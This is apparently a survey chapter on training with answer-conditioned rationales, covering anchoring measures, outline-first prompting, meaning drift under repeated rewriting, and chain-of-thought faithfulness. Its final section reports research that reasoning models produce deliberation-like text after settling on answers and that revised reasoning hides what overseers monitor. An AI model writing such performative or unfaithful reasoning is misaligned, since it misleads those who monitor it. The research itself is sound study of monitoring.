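The first and last columns show that all six students scored 5.5 to 8.6 points lower when trained on answer-conditioned text. This confirms Lee and colleagues' main result with about 300 times as many examples and a far stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writing the text.

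The translator is less successful than Tang and colleagues' summary suggests. They emphasize that the two 4-billion-parameter students kept 95% of the accuracy of answer-blind training with about 36% of the compute. But those students would have kept 83% without translation. For the four larger students, translation recovered between 4% and 27% of the lost accuracy. It helped most when the original text was very poor. When the text came from Kimi-K3, which tended to reveal the answer early, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 7.4 with the untranslated text and 26.2 with the translated text.

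Telling the writer to hide the answer is not a reliable substitute. Adding a threat of punishment for revealing the answer lowered every student's average score. Peng and colleagues found that a writer that has to avoid the answer tracks it more closely.

The translator may also change a rationale's argument when repairing it. Its training target is an independent solution to the same problem, which may use a different method from the text being translated. The system rewards resemblance to solutions written without seeing the answer in general, and has no term for keeping the original argument. The change may be desirable here, because the student needs a derivation that it could have found.

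### How far the results reach

All of these losses occurred in tasks where the student has to work out an answer over many steps, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to such tasks. They found no loss on two multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the answer-blind student scored 37.6 and the answer-conditioned one 40.2. On a sample of MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 54.8 and 54.0.

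That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. Both students had trained on mathematics, so the tests show that the bad habit didn't spread to multiple-choice questions, but not what would happen if a student trained on answer-conditioned rationales for such questions. GPQA Diamond also requires a good deal of reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored only 41.9 on it before training, whereas Yao and colleagues, who developed Self-Rewriting, measured 55.1 for the same model. The test settings may have left the students less room to reason, which would make a fault in long reasoning hard to detect.

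Neither Lee and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested story scoring. A coherence score of 2 can't be derived from a story the way 30 cm can be derived from the sides of a triangle, and a model may be able to judge a story without a long search. The main fault that Lee and colleagues identified is also less likely in EvolvR, because its prompt requires the analysis to come before the score. But Kim and colleagues' results give more reason to worry that EvolvR's confidence test discards useful doubt.

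A model that is shown a wrong answer is likely to write a rationale that supports it. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the correct answer in a teacher model's prompt with a random wrong one. Teachers that saw the wrong answer gave it as their own four to five times as often as teachers whose prompts included no answer.

The studies also did not test light editing. Lee and colleagues' model wrote new reasoning from a problem and an answer. Kim and colleagues' model started from a full solution but condensed it to about a seventh of the usual length, which is much more than a change of wording. The closest either study came to a light edit was deleting one line from each harmful chain, which improved the training data.

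A revision that removes the search from a rationale can do damage even when the reviser doesn't know the answer. Yin and colleagues' model shortened its own solutions without seeing the verified answer, and training on those shortened solutions alone still destroyed most of its accuracy.

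## Measuring how much a rationale depends on the answer

Training a student model on a set of rationales can show that the set does harm, but it is expensive and doesn't identify which rationales are harmful. Peng and colleagues, at Peking University and Nanbeige Lab, tried to measure how strongly a rationale depends on the answer its writer could see. They released their paper in February 2026 and later revised it for ICML, a machine learning conference. The revision replaced one of their three measures and reversed part of the main finding.

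One study of answer-conditioned rationales uses open-ended requests, such as a request to explain why people behave in a certain way, so the "answer" is a whole written response rather than a number or a score. In this study, "anchoring" means a rationale's dependence on that response.

### Three measures of anchoring

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's words that the rationale repeats in the same order:

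A_lex = LCS(r, y) / |y|

Here r is the rationale, y is the answer and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The revised version ignores words that are also in the question, since any relevant rationale would use them. A model can lower this score just by choosing synonyms.

Trajectory anchoring is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token of the rationale:

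A_traj = (1/|r|) Σ [H(next token | x, r so far) − H(next token | x, y, r so far)]

H is entropy, x is the question, and the sum runs over every position in the rationale. Suppose a rationale about a story has reached the words "The ending is". Without the score, a model assigns equal probability to "abrupt", "flat", "clever" and "moving", so the entropy is 2 bits. If the model is given the score, 2 out of 5, only "abrupt" and "flat" remain likely and the entropy falls to 1 bit, so the gap at this position is 1 bit. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the gap at only five positions, between 10% and 90% of the way through each rationale.

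Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the rationale helps a model predict the answer:

ℓ(y | context) = (1/|y|) log₂ P(y | context)

A_prob = [ℓ(y | x, r) − ℓ(y | x)] / [−ℓ(y | x)]

Negative results count as 0. Suppose the answer is a single token, ℓ is its base-2 log probability, and a model gives the answer a probability of 1/4 from the story alone and 1/2 after reading the rationale. Then ℓ rises from −2 to −1, and A_prob is (−1 + 2) / 2 = 0.5. A rationale that makes the answer certain scores 1, and one that doesn't help scores 0.

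### The experiment and its reference texts

Peng and colleagues took 10,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each request, Qwen3-Max, a large model, wrote several responses, scored them, combined the best parts and repeated the process to produce one polished response. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then received the request and the polished response and wrote a rationale leading from the request to the response. It also supplied the probabilities for the measures.

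To see what low and high scores look like, the researchers also scored four reference texts. The first was a rationale that the model wrote without seeing the response. The second was such a rationale with the response pasted onto the end, which should raise probabilistic anchoring. The third was meant to have high trajectory anchoring, and consisted of the response with all its content words deleted, leaving only words like "the" and "if". The fourth was the response itself, which should score high on every measure.

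The scores mostly came out as intended, but the measures overlap. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B, appending the response raised probabilistic anchoring to 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, but it also raised trajectory anchoring to 69.8.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to instruct the writer not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues tested a neutral prompt and two suppression prompts. One suppression prompt repeats three times that the explanation must not state or hint at the solution. The other also forbids any sign of having "peeked" and threatens that the model will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

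The table gives the revised version's scores, multiplied by 100. The lexical figure for suppression follows from the published median of the methods.

| Rationales | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the response | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Neutral prompt | 15.0 | 31.5 | 5.8 |
| Suppression, average of both prompts | 12.8 | 34.7 | 5.6 |

Suppression made the rationales repeat less of the response's wording, but it raised trajectory anchoring, the degree to which their wording depended on the response, by about a tenth.

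The February version claimed that suppression also raised probabilistic anchoring, by 20% with the threatening prompt, but in the revised results probabilistic anchoring falls by about 5% with that prompt. The February version also used a measure called entropic anchoring, based on how uncertainty rises and falls over a rationale. The researchers dropped it because it was sensitive to length and formatting. The abstract by Peng and colleagues on the conference's page still states that suppression increases both kinds of anchoring, and the documentation for their public code, *SSR*, still lists the entropic measure.

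The remaining effect is not very robust. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 out of 100 to 50.8 with one suppression prompt and 50.4 with the other. Two more methods tested on the smaller model, QA-SUP and PG-SUP, which are apparently also forms of suppression, had the opposite effect. Their trajectory scores were slightly below the neutral prompt's, but their rationales made the response easier to predict.

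### Is it like trying not to think of a white bear?

Peng and colleagues explain the rise with ironic process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner developed. People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more, because checking for the forbidden thought keeps it in mind. On this account, a model that must not reveal an answer has to keep representing it to avoid it, which draws the rationale closer to the answer.

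The appendix presents this as a hypothesis and describes three ways to test it, all left for future work. If it is correct, suppression should increase the model's attention to the answer while it writes, make the answer easier to detect in the model's internal activity, and increase the effect that changing that activity has on the output.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) ran tests similar to the first two, though not with rationales. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with an added instruction either to include a white bear or not to mention one. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the concept in the model's internal activity. The probes detected the concept much more easily when it was forbidden than when the prompt never mentioned it, but less easily than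 when the prompt asked for it. Average attention to the concept's words was also lower when it was forbidden than when it was requested, although a few parts of the model showed the reverse.

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contains the answer whether or not the model is allowed to reveal it. The relevant comparison is therefore between a forbidden concept and a requested one, and the probes showed no general strengthening of the forbidden concept. They do support the weaker claim that a model can keep using information it doesn't mention. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also describes a component of GPT-2 Small that works against any rebound by making forbidden words less likely.

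The rise in trajectory anchoring may have a simpler explanation. A writer that has to avoid the answer's words must use indirect ones, such as "the chase stops halfway" instead of "the ending is abrupt". Indirect wording may be hard to predict from the question alone but easier to predict when the answer is also given, so the gap would grow without any monitoring. One could test this by replacing the answer's words with synonyms in the neutral rationales and measuring trajectory anchoring again.

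### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues' own remedy is Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR). The model first writes an outline of 6 to 12 steps, the skeleton, and then a paragraph of reasoning for each step:

S ~ P(S | x, y), then r ~ P(r | S, x, y)

Each step in the skeleton S has one of eight labels (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarize, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short description of what to do without the result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". A skeleton for scoring a story's coherence might have four steps that would suit any score: decide what coherence requires, follow each plot thread to its end, check the names and weigh the problems.

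The writer can still see the answer in both stages. Peng and colleagues prove a limit only on what the outline can reveal. If I is the information that one text carries about another, then

I(y; r | x) ≤ I(y; S | x) + I(y; r | x, S)

For an outline with a fixed number n of steps, the first term on the right is at most n log₂ 8 bits for the labels, plus any information the descriptions reveal. The labels for ten steps can therefore carry up to 30 bits, which is little compared with a long response but far more than a writer would need to encode a score from 1 to 5. The second term, which covers the reasoning itself, has no useful limit, so experiments are needed to show whether SSR reduces anchoring overall.

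SSR scored lower than the neutral and suppression prompts on all three kinds of anchoring: 11.4 for lexical, 22.8 for trajectory and 4.6 for probabilistic. Its trajectory score is still about ten times that of rationales written without the response. A judge model found that 98.9% of the SSR rationales still led toward the same kind of response, compared with 99.6% for the neutral prompt, so off-topic rationales don't explain the lower scores.

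These results don't show that removing the ban caused the improvement. The SSR prompt is much longer than the others and includes its own instructions against reusing the response's wording, so its advantage could come from more detailed guidance as well as from the outline.

In a more direct test, the researchers kept the request, replaced the response in the prompt with a different one, and had the model write the rationale again. On a measure of changed wording, the neutral rationales scored 0.812 and the SSR rationales 0.799. Some wording would change even with the same response, because the model samples its text, but the small difference between the two scores suggests that the response still strongly influenced SSR's rationales.

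### What students learned from the outlined rationales

The researchers had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, write rationales for 100,000 training requests. For another version, called SSR-D, they first fine-tuned the rationale writer on examples of outlines with matching reasoning. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, one of the four students. ArenaHard tests models on difficult open-ended requests, EQ-Bench on emotional situations, IFEval on precise instructions, and MultiChallenge on long conversations.

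| Training rationales | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench | IFEval | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.8 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Suppression with threat | 52.8 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| SSR, by prompt only | 56.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Suppression had mixed results across benchmarks. The threatening prompt did better than the neutral one on ArenaHard for all four students, and on EQ-Bench and IFEval for three of them, but worse on MultiChallenge for all four.

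Peng and colleagues report that SSR-D outperforms suppression by up to 10%. On the first four tests, the largest difference for any student is 8.6 points. Differences of 10 points or more occur only on the small AIME test, where every version of the training lowered scores. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on that test before training and lost more than 25 points even with SSR-D.

SSR-D also had an advantage over the suppression prompts because the examples for its rationale writer came from the reasoning of Qwen3-Max, a stronger model. The February version lists a different model, NBG-3.5-Pro, as the writer of the SSR-D rationales, while the revised version attributes the same ArenaHard score to the fine-tuned Qwen3-235B. SSR by prompt alone is the fairer comparison, and for Qwen3-8B it beat the threatening prompt by 1.4 to 6.4 points on the first four tests.

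The researchers then removed parts of SSR-D in turn. Qwen3-8B's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 55.8 without the labels and to 53.4 without the descriptions of the steps. When the model wrote the outline and the reasoning together, instead of finishing the outline first, the score fell to 52.2, not far above the 50.8 for neutral rationales. The order was the same on a second test, GPQA Diamond. The labels alone therefore explain little of the gain, and finishing the outline before writing the reasoning seems to matter most.

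### What a high score can mean

A sound argument should make its conclusion easier to predict, so high probabilistic anchoring is not necessarily a fault. Suppose a model gives the answer "30" a probability of 1/16 when it first reads the right-triangle problem. After correct steps that end in 5 + 12 + 13, the probability should be close to 1, and so should A_prob. A rationale that only stated "30" would score about the same.

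In Peng and colleagues' data, even good unaided reasoning scored near zero because an open-ended request has many acceptable responses, and reasoning about the request can't predict the exact wording of one. The threshold for a high score therefore depends on the task. A very low score can also be a bad sign. Rationales from one comparison method, FDB, made the response only slightly easier to predict, but only 95.5% of them led toward the right kind of response.

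Some developers even train models to raise this kind of score. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to explain solutions it had been given. The reward is

reward = r_SS − λ r_KL

The first term, r_SS, is high when a student model assigns the solution a high probability after reading the explanation, so it rewards something close to probabilistic anchoring. An explanation could score well on this term just by repeating the solution, so the second term, r_KL, penalizes words that are likely under the explainer because it is given the solution, but unlikely under the student, which is given only the question. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

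The results suggest that answer-conditioned rationales can be good training data if developers control this difference. Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on explanations for 17,000 problems, and it averaged 49.5 on three math and science tests. A student trained with an existing method, which used edited reasoning from a far larger model, averaged 46.6. The explanations did not cause the damage that Lee and colleagues measured, but these students started as ordinary chat models and had less skill at long reasoning to lose.

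Trajectory anchoring is closer to this penalty and can sometimes distinguish a derivation from an argument built backward from the answer. In the triangle problem, a model that sees only the question would predict the Pythagorean theorem but not a subtraction from 30. But a legitimate step that is hard to predict, such as the key idea in a difficult proof, would also raise the score.

The measure also has a weakness in that it compares how uncertain the two predictions are, not what they predict. Suppose a rationale reads "The brother's return has no explanation, which". A model that isn't given the score may predict a complaint with high confidence, while a model given a score of 4 may predict an excuse with equal confidence. The two entropies are equal, so the gap is zero, even though the score has reversed the judgment. The KL divergence would register the difference because it compares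 the probabilities themselves. Peng and colleagues report it as an additional check, and it rises by only 3% to 4% under suppression.

The gap can even be negative. Peng and colleagues argue that it is non-negative on average because extra information reduces uncertainty, but a language model's predictions need not follow this rule. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that on failed attempts, a model that could see a reference solution was more uncertain about how to continue, perhaps because it detected that the reasoning was going wrong. Positive and negative gaps could then cancel in the average.

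### A proposal for measuring revisions

Peng and colleagues scored newly written rationales, but a developer could use the same measures on a rationale r and its revision r′. The following procedure is a proposal that still needs testing. One model, ideally not the one that wrote or revised the text, would score both versions with the same question and answer, and the developer would look at the change in each score:

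ΔA = A(r′) − A(r)

Probabilistic anchoring would be a better measure if negative scores were not raised to 0. The first lighthouse rationale listed two faults but concluded with a 4. Suppose that a model gives the 4 a probability of 1/4 from the story alone, 1/16 after reading that rationale and 1/2 after reading the revision. The first rationale then scores −1 and the revision 0.5. Raising the −1 to 0 would hide that the first rationale's reasoning counted against its conclusion.

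EvolvR's confidence test rewards a rise of this kind, which may be a real improvement. The developer would also need to know whether the new reasons make sense without the score. The KL divergence between predictions with and without the score is more suitable for checking this than the entropy gap. If the conclusion becomes easier to predict while the divergence stays the same, the reviser has probably made the argument clearer. If the divergence also rises, the reviser may have chosen its reasons to fit the score.

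*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) rescored the same reasoning with different kinds of extra information in the prompt, including an unrelated solution, and found that a model's predictions reflect everything in the prompt. Some divergence might therefore come from adding any text at all. As a control, a developer could measure the divergence again with a different score in the prompt and compare the two results. The developer could also have a second reviser, which never sees the score, rewrite a draft with the score removed. This would help separate the effects of the fixed score from those of rewriting in general.

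Measuring how predictable the answer is at several points in the rationale would also be useful. Peng and colleagues did this and found that SSR rationales revealed more of the response than neutral ones in the first quarter, but less by the end. In a revision, a sharp rise in predictability near the start could mean that the reviser has moved the conclusion to the front, where Lee and colleagues found it harmed students most.

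None of these scores would detect every change of argument. In the earlier example of a story with an abrupt ending and inconsistent names, the two complaints may predict the score of 2 equally well, so the developer would have to compare the reasons directly.

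## Repeated rewriting and the loss of meaning

One way to detect drift is to compare the reasons in a rationale directly with those in its rewrite. A rewrite can lose a reason, add one, or state one more strongly. Suppose a rationale for a coherence score of 2 reads, "The chase never reaches an end, and the last scene may feel abrupt," and a model rewrites it as, "The last scene is abrupt, and the dialogue is dull." The rewrite omits the point about the chase, adds one about the dialogue, and changes "may feel abrupt" to "is abrupt."

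Changes like these can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, as in Self-Refine. Most experiments on this build-up use ordinary prose.

### Passing a text along a chain

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were book summaries, film scripts and news articles of 100 to 200 words. In one article, a lorry driver has to pay a fine after his load of slabs falls off on a bend and wrecks a passing car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated this article into Thai and back. After two rounds, the car is worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus receives a $50,000 fine. After 100, a small car receives $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

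The researchers measured the loss by splitting each new version into single claims and having a judge model check each claim against the original. Translation through French lost little meaning per round, while translation through Thai lost much more. In chains that mixed several languages and models, the share of supported claims fell below 8% within ten rounds and ended at 4%.

Translation probably does more damage than rewriting within one language. In a test closer to refinement, models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles under instructions to preserve the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original, while factual accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

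Drift can also have a direction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 rounds with six models and 20 starting texts. The models had to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

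If s is between −1 and 1, chains approach the value I / (1 − s) from any starting point. For example, if I is 400 characters and s is 0.6, a text of 2,000 characters shrinks to 1,600 in one step and one of 500 grows to 700, and both approach 1,000 over further steps. Every combination of model, task and property had such an end point. The pull toward it was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text. These measures don't measure content, but they suggest that repeated revision could make rationales more alike in length and tone, regardless of their original content.

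*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested more demanding edits on documents from 52 professional fields. Each edit was paired with its reverse, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merging them, so a perfect model would restore the original. For each kind of document, a program scored how closely the final content matched the original. A recipe's score stays the same if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but drops sharply if it becomes 800 g.

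After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost an average of 50% of the content, and the best three had lost an average of 25%. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice. Newer models may well do better, since OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

A rewrite can also keep every claim but make some sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. In one example, lung disease is a possible explanation for an X-ray feature in the original report but the cause in Qwen3-8B's paraphrase. A judge model found that certainty had changed in 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most models raised certainty more often than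 they lowered it.

When the models paraphrased their own output five times, the scientific sentences changed mainly in the first round, but the inflation of certainty in the medical sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one round and 40% after five. These rates are rough because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, although the judge model matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did.

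### Why small losses accumulate

In a simple chain, each round starts from the latest version, so a reason that one rewrite drops is unlikely to return. Suppose that each round keeps a given reason with probability 0.95, independently of the other reasons and rounds. The share of reasons that survives ten rounds is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If each rewrite has a 5% chance of losing any given reason, independently of the others, a rationale with five reasons would keep about three of them on average after ten rewrites. The chance that all five survive would be 0.95^50, or about 8%.

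Real losses don't follow this formula closely. The table compares how much content the three best models in the document experiment preserved with how much they would have preserved if losses had continued at the rate of the first two edits.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
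| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

All three lost less than a constant rate of loss predicts. This may be partly because some content is more fragile and disappears early. If half of the reasons survive each round with probability 0.99 and half with probability 0.91, the average is 0.95, but 65% survive ten rounds and 48% survive twenty. If every reason survived each round with probability 0.95, those figures would be 60% and 36%.

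Losses also tend to happen together. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no such drop. Suppose that in each round a rationale has a 5% chance of losing all five reasons and otherwise loses none. On average, about 60% of reasons still survive ten rounds, but they are all in the 60% of rationales that are complete, and the rest have lost everything. The average survival rate is therefore a poor measure of how many rationales remain complete.

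A model can lose many points at once by merging them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that kept 50 notes on household tasks. In one update, the model replaced all 50 with a single ten-step procedure, which blurred distinctions such as heating versus cooling an object. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls a similar sudden shortening "context collapse". A model revising a rationale could likewise replace five specific complaints with "the story lacks coherence".

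Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds and found that the wording began to alternate, with each version resembling the one two rounds earlier. Polishing and clarifying had the same effect. Once a text enters this cycle, further rounds may do little new damage, but they don't restore what earlier rounds removed.

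Including earlier drafts in the prompt can help the model recover a lost reason, but it can also preserve mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that errors in earlier drafts bias later attempts, and that this bias lowered one model's accuracy over repeated refinement.

### Instructions and settings that help

Stricter instructions reduced the loss in several experiments but did not prevent it. Mohamed and colleagues preserved more facts with a translation prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. Together, these instructions lowered the share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty mainly made the models lower certainty about as often as they raised it.

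The evidence on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is mixed. At almost zero temperature, Llama-3.1-8B lost a few facts in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stabilized, while at the highest setting it kept losing them. But in the certainty experiment, zero temperature increased distortion, mostly toward greater confidence. Both results could hold if a model's most likely wording keeps the facts but sounds more confident than the source. A developer who lowers the temperature to protect the numbers in a rationale may therefore remove some of the uncertainty it expressed.

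Shorter documents also lose less content. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those with about 10,000. Removing unrelated files from the prompt raised its average score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered the score to 68.3%, even though the tools might have let it avoid regenerating whole documents. The researchers used only a basic set of tools, so a better editing system might still help.

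### How far this applies to rationales

Few studies measure drift between versions of a rationale, and none of these chain experiments used rationales. The closest measurement is in *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which had a model condense blocks of mathematical, scientific and programming reasoning to about a sixth of their length. A judge model scored each summary out of ten, mostly for keeping formulas, numbers and the names of methods. Only 28% of first attempts scored at least eight, and the others often left out a formula or value that later reasoning needed. Condensing text this heavily should lose more than lightly polishing it, although Self-Rewriting's reviser typically halved its text.

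The tendencies to merge points and sound more certain probably carry over from ordinary prose to rationales, especially those about stories, which are ordinary prose themselves. Mathematical reasoning is different because a model that still has the question can recalculate a missing value, whereas it can't recover the price of a car from a news article that no longer mentions it.

A reviser with access to the story can also replace a lost reason with a new one. The survival calculation counts only losses, not replacements, so a rationale could contain five reasons after every round while fewer and fewer of them came from the original. Losing one reason may also do more damage than losing one detail from a news article, which usually still makes sense without it. If an argument loses a step that the others depend on, its conclusion no longer follows.

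### Checking a revision against the original

To check for lost meaning, the developer must keep the original rationale. When a rationale is rewritten several times, the developer should compare each new version with the original as well as the previous version, since each round may look acceptable while the total change is large. Counts of rejected outputs can't replace this comparison. For example, EvolvR's 7.7% loss after refinement is the share of rationales discarded and doesn't measure the reasons lost in rewriting.

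For arithmetic, a program can check whether a rewrite keeps the original steps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) represents a rationale as a graph in which each node is a calculation and each link connects a calculation to a later one that uses its result. Two versions match if they contain the same calculations and values, linked in the same way. In the triangle example, a rewrite that goes straight from the two legs to "the third side is 13" would not match because it omits the squares and the square root.

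The method has no direct equivalent for a story analysis, where someone would have to list the reasons and look for each one. Wang and Reid's automatic check was a trained classifier that used the graph along with other features, including length. They also added a model judge, whose verdicts matched those of a stronger model in 88.3% of cases, but agreement beyond chance was only moderate.

An even simpler check compares the numbers in the two texts. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to 400 paraphrased questions and found 13 differences, all between equivalent quantities such as "a decade" and "10 years". The check is easy to run, but it can't detect a calculation that uses the right numbers for the wrong reason.

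General similarity scores are of limited use for detecting lost meaning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) compared the rationales models wrote for programs as the wording of the task changed. More than half of the noticeably different rationales still came with code that passed the original tests, so new wording is not good evidence of a new method. A small edit, such as changing "often" to "always", can also change the meaning while leaving the text almost identical.

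Entailment is a better test of meaning. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If the revision entails the original, it has lost nothing, and if the original entails the revision, it has added nothing. Both checks are needed because a revision that changes "the ending may be abrupt" to "the ending is abrupt" still entails the original, so the first check alone would miss the added certainty. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) uses an entailment model to find contradictions between the steps of a rationale. Looking only for contradictions between two versions would be too weak, since a revision can drop a reason without contradicting the original.

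Model judges can miss a change when the text around it also changes, even if they would otherwise catch it. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly". Four judges saw each passage with only that change, then with the surrounding sentences also reworded, and then with the same rewording and a checklist covering qualifications, frequency, scope and causal claims. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the changed passages.

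| Judge | Planted change only | Surroundings reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

DeepSeek sometimes noticed the change and approved it anyway, once calling it a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist helped every judge, but it may make them reject sound rewrites. With it, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed. The experiment included no full paraphrases that kept the meaning. Kaliutau also recommends showing reviewers the original phrase next to the edited sentence, which would make a change like "roughly" to "exactly" easy to see.

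A check that identifies missing content can guide a repair. In *MEMENTO*, the judge returned comments such as "Missing formula", followed by the formula itself, and the model revised its summary. The share of summaries that passed rose from 28% to 92%. The same judge wrote the comments and graded the results, so a separate judge might have passed fewer.

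## Whether a revised rationale still shows how the answer was reached

A revision can make a rationale clearer but a worse record of how the model reached its answer. The model discussed earlier gave a story a 2 for coherence mainly because it was short. Its first rationale might read: "Only a page long, so probably a 2. The story breaks off in the middle of the chase, and the ending is too abrupt." A reviser would sensibly cut the first sentence, since length has nothing to do with coherence. The revised rationale would be a better argument for the score, but it would no longer show that the model chose the score mainly because of length.

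This matters to people who oversee a model by reading its reasoning. They look for errors, cheating and other unwanted behavior that the final answer may not reveal, sometimes using another model as a monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) from faithfulness. In the example, the cut improves legibility but reduces faithfulness.

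Some readers already see only a rewritten version of a model's reasoning, so they can't check what the rewrite left out. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users summaries of its reasoning models' chains of thought instead of the originals, and Anthropic offers summaries as one of several options.

Reasoning can be useful without being faithful, because a monitor may spot an error in a text that misdescribes the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore argues that developers should support claims that reasoning is faithful separately from claims that it can be monitored. Training pressure on the reasoning text can also make it less informative to overseers, according to research reviewed in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026).

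A reviser that wants to keep the important steps may not be able to identify them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance as

importance = P(same final answer | reasoning through this step) − P(same final answer | reasoning before this step)

Each probability is an estimate from having the model finish its response 50 times from that point. In one geometry solution, the model began two steps with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested that there was a mistake somewhere. The step that uncovered a sign error raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, while the other had no effect.

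Language models that read the text identified important steps better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. Fine-tuning a model for this task helped considerably with responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. But developers are most likely to revise and train on correct responses. A reviser that trims repeated self-checks from these responses could easily delete the check that affected the answer and keep one that didn't.

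### The original may have been unfaithful too

One reply is that revision can't destroy a true account if the original rationale never gave one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested three ways of predicting the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at successive points in their reasoning. The first used a probe trained on the model's internal activity, the second interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and the third used a monitor that read the text so far and reported whether it indicated an answer.

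On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from early on, well before the monitor could predict the answer from the text. The models were producing text that looked like deliberation after they had, in effect, settled on an answer. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the monitor's accuracy rose at closer to the same rate as the probe's. The researchers measured the difference between the two rates, where 0 means that they were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

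The reply is therefore strongest for easy questions, where tidying the text may lose little information that an overseer needs. Tidying can lose more on hard questions. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted considerably. The evidence was inconsistent on whether each hesitation coincided with a shift, but hesitation in a response still indicated that the model had been uncertain about the question, so a reviser that removes it makes a hard question look easy.

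An original rationale can also be incomplete without being false. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated this test with three small models, and at least 80% of the rationales failed. Many of the same rationales passed other faithfulness tests, such as checking whether the answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots.

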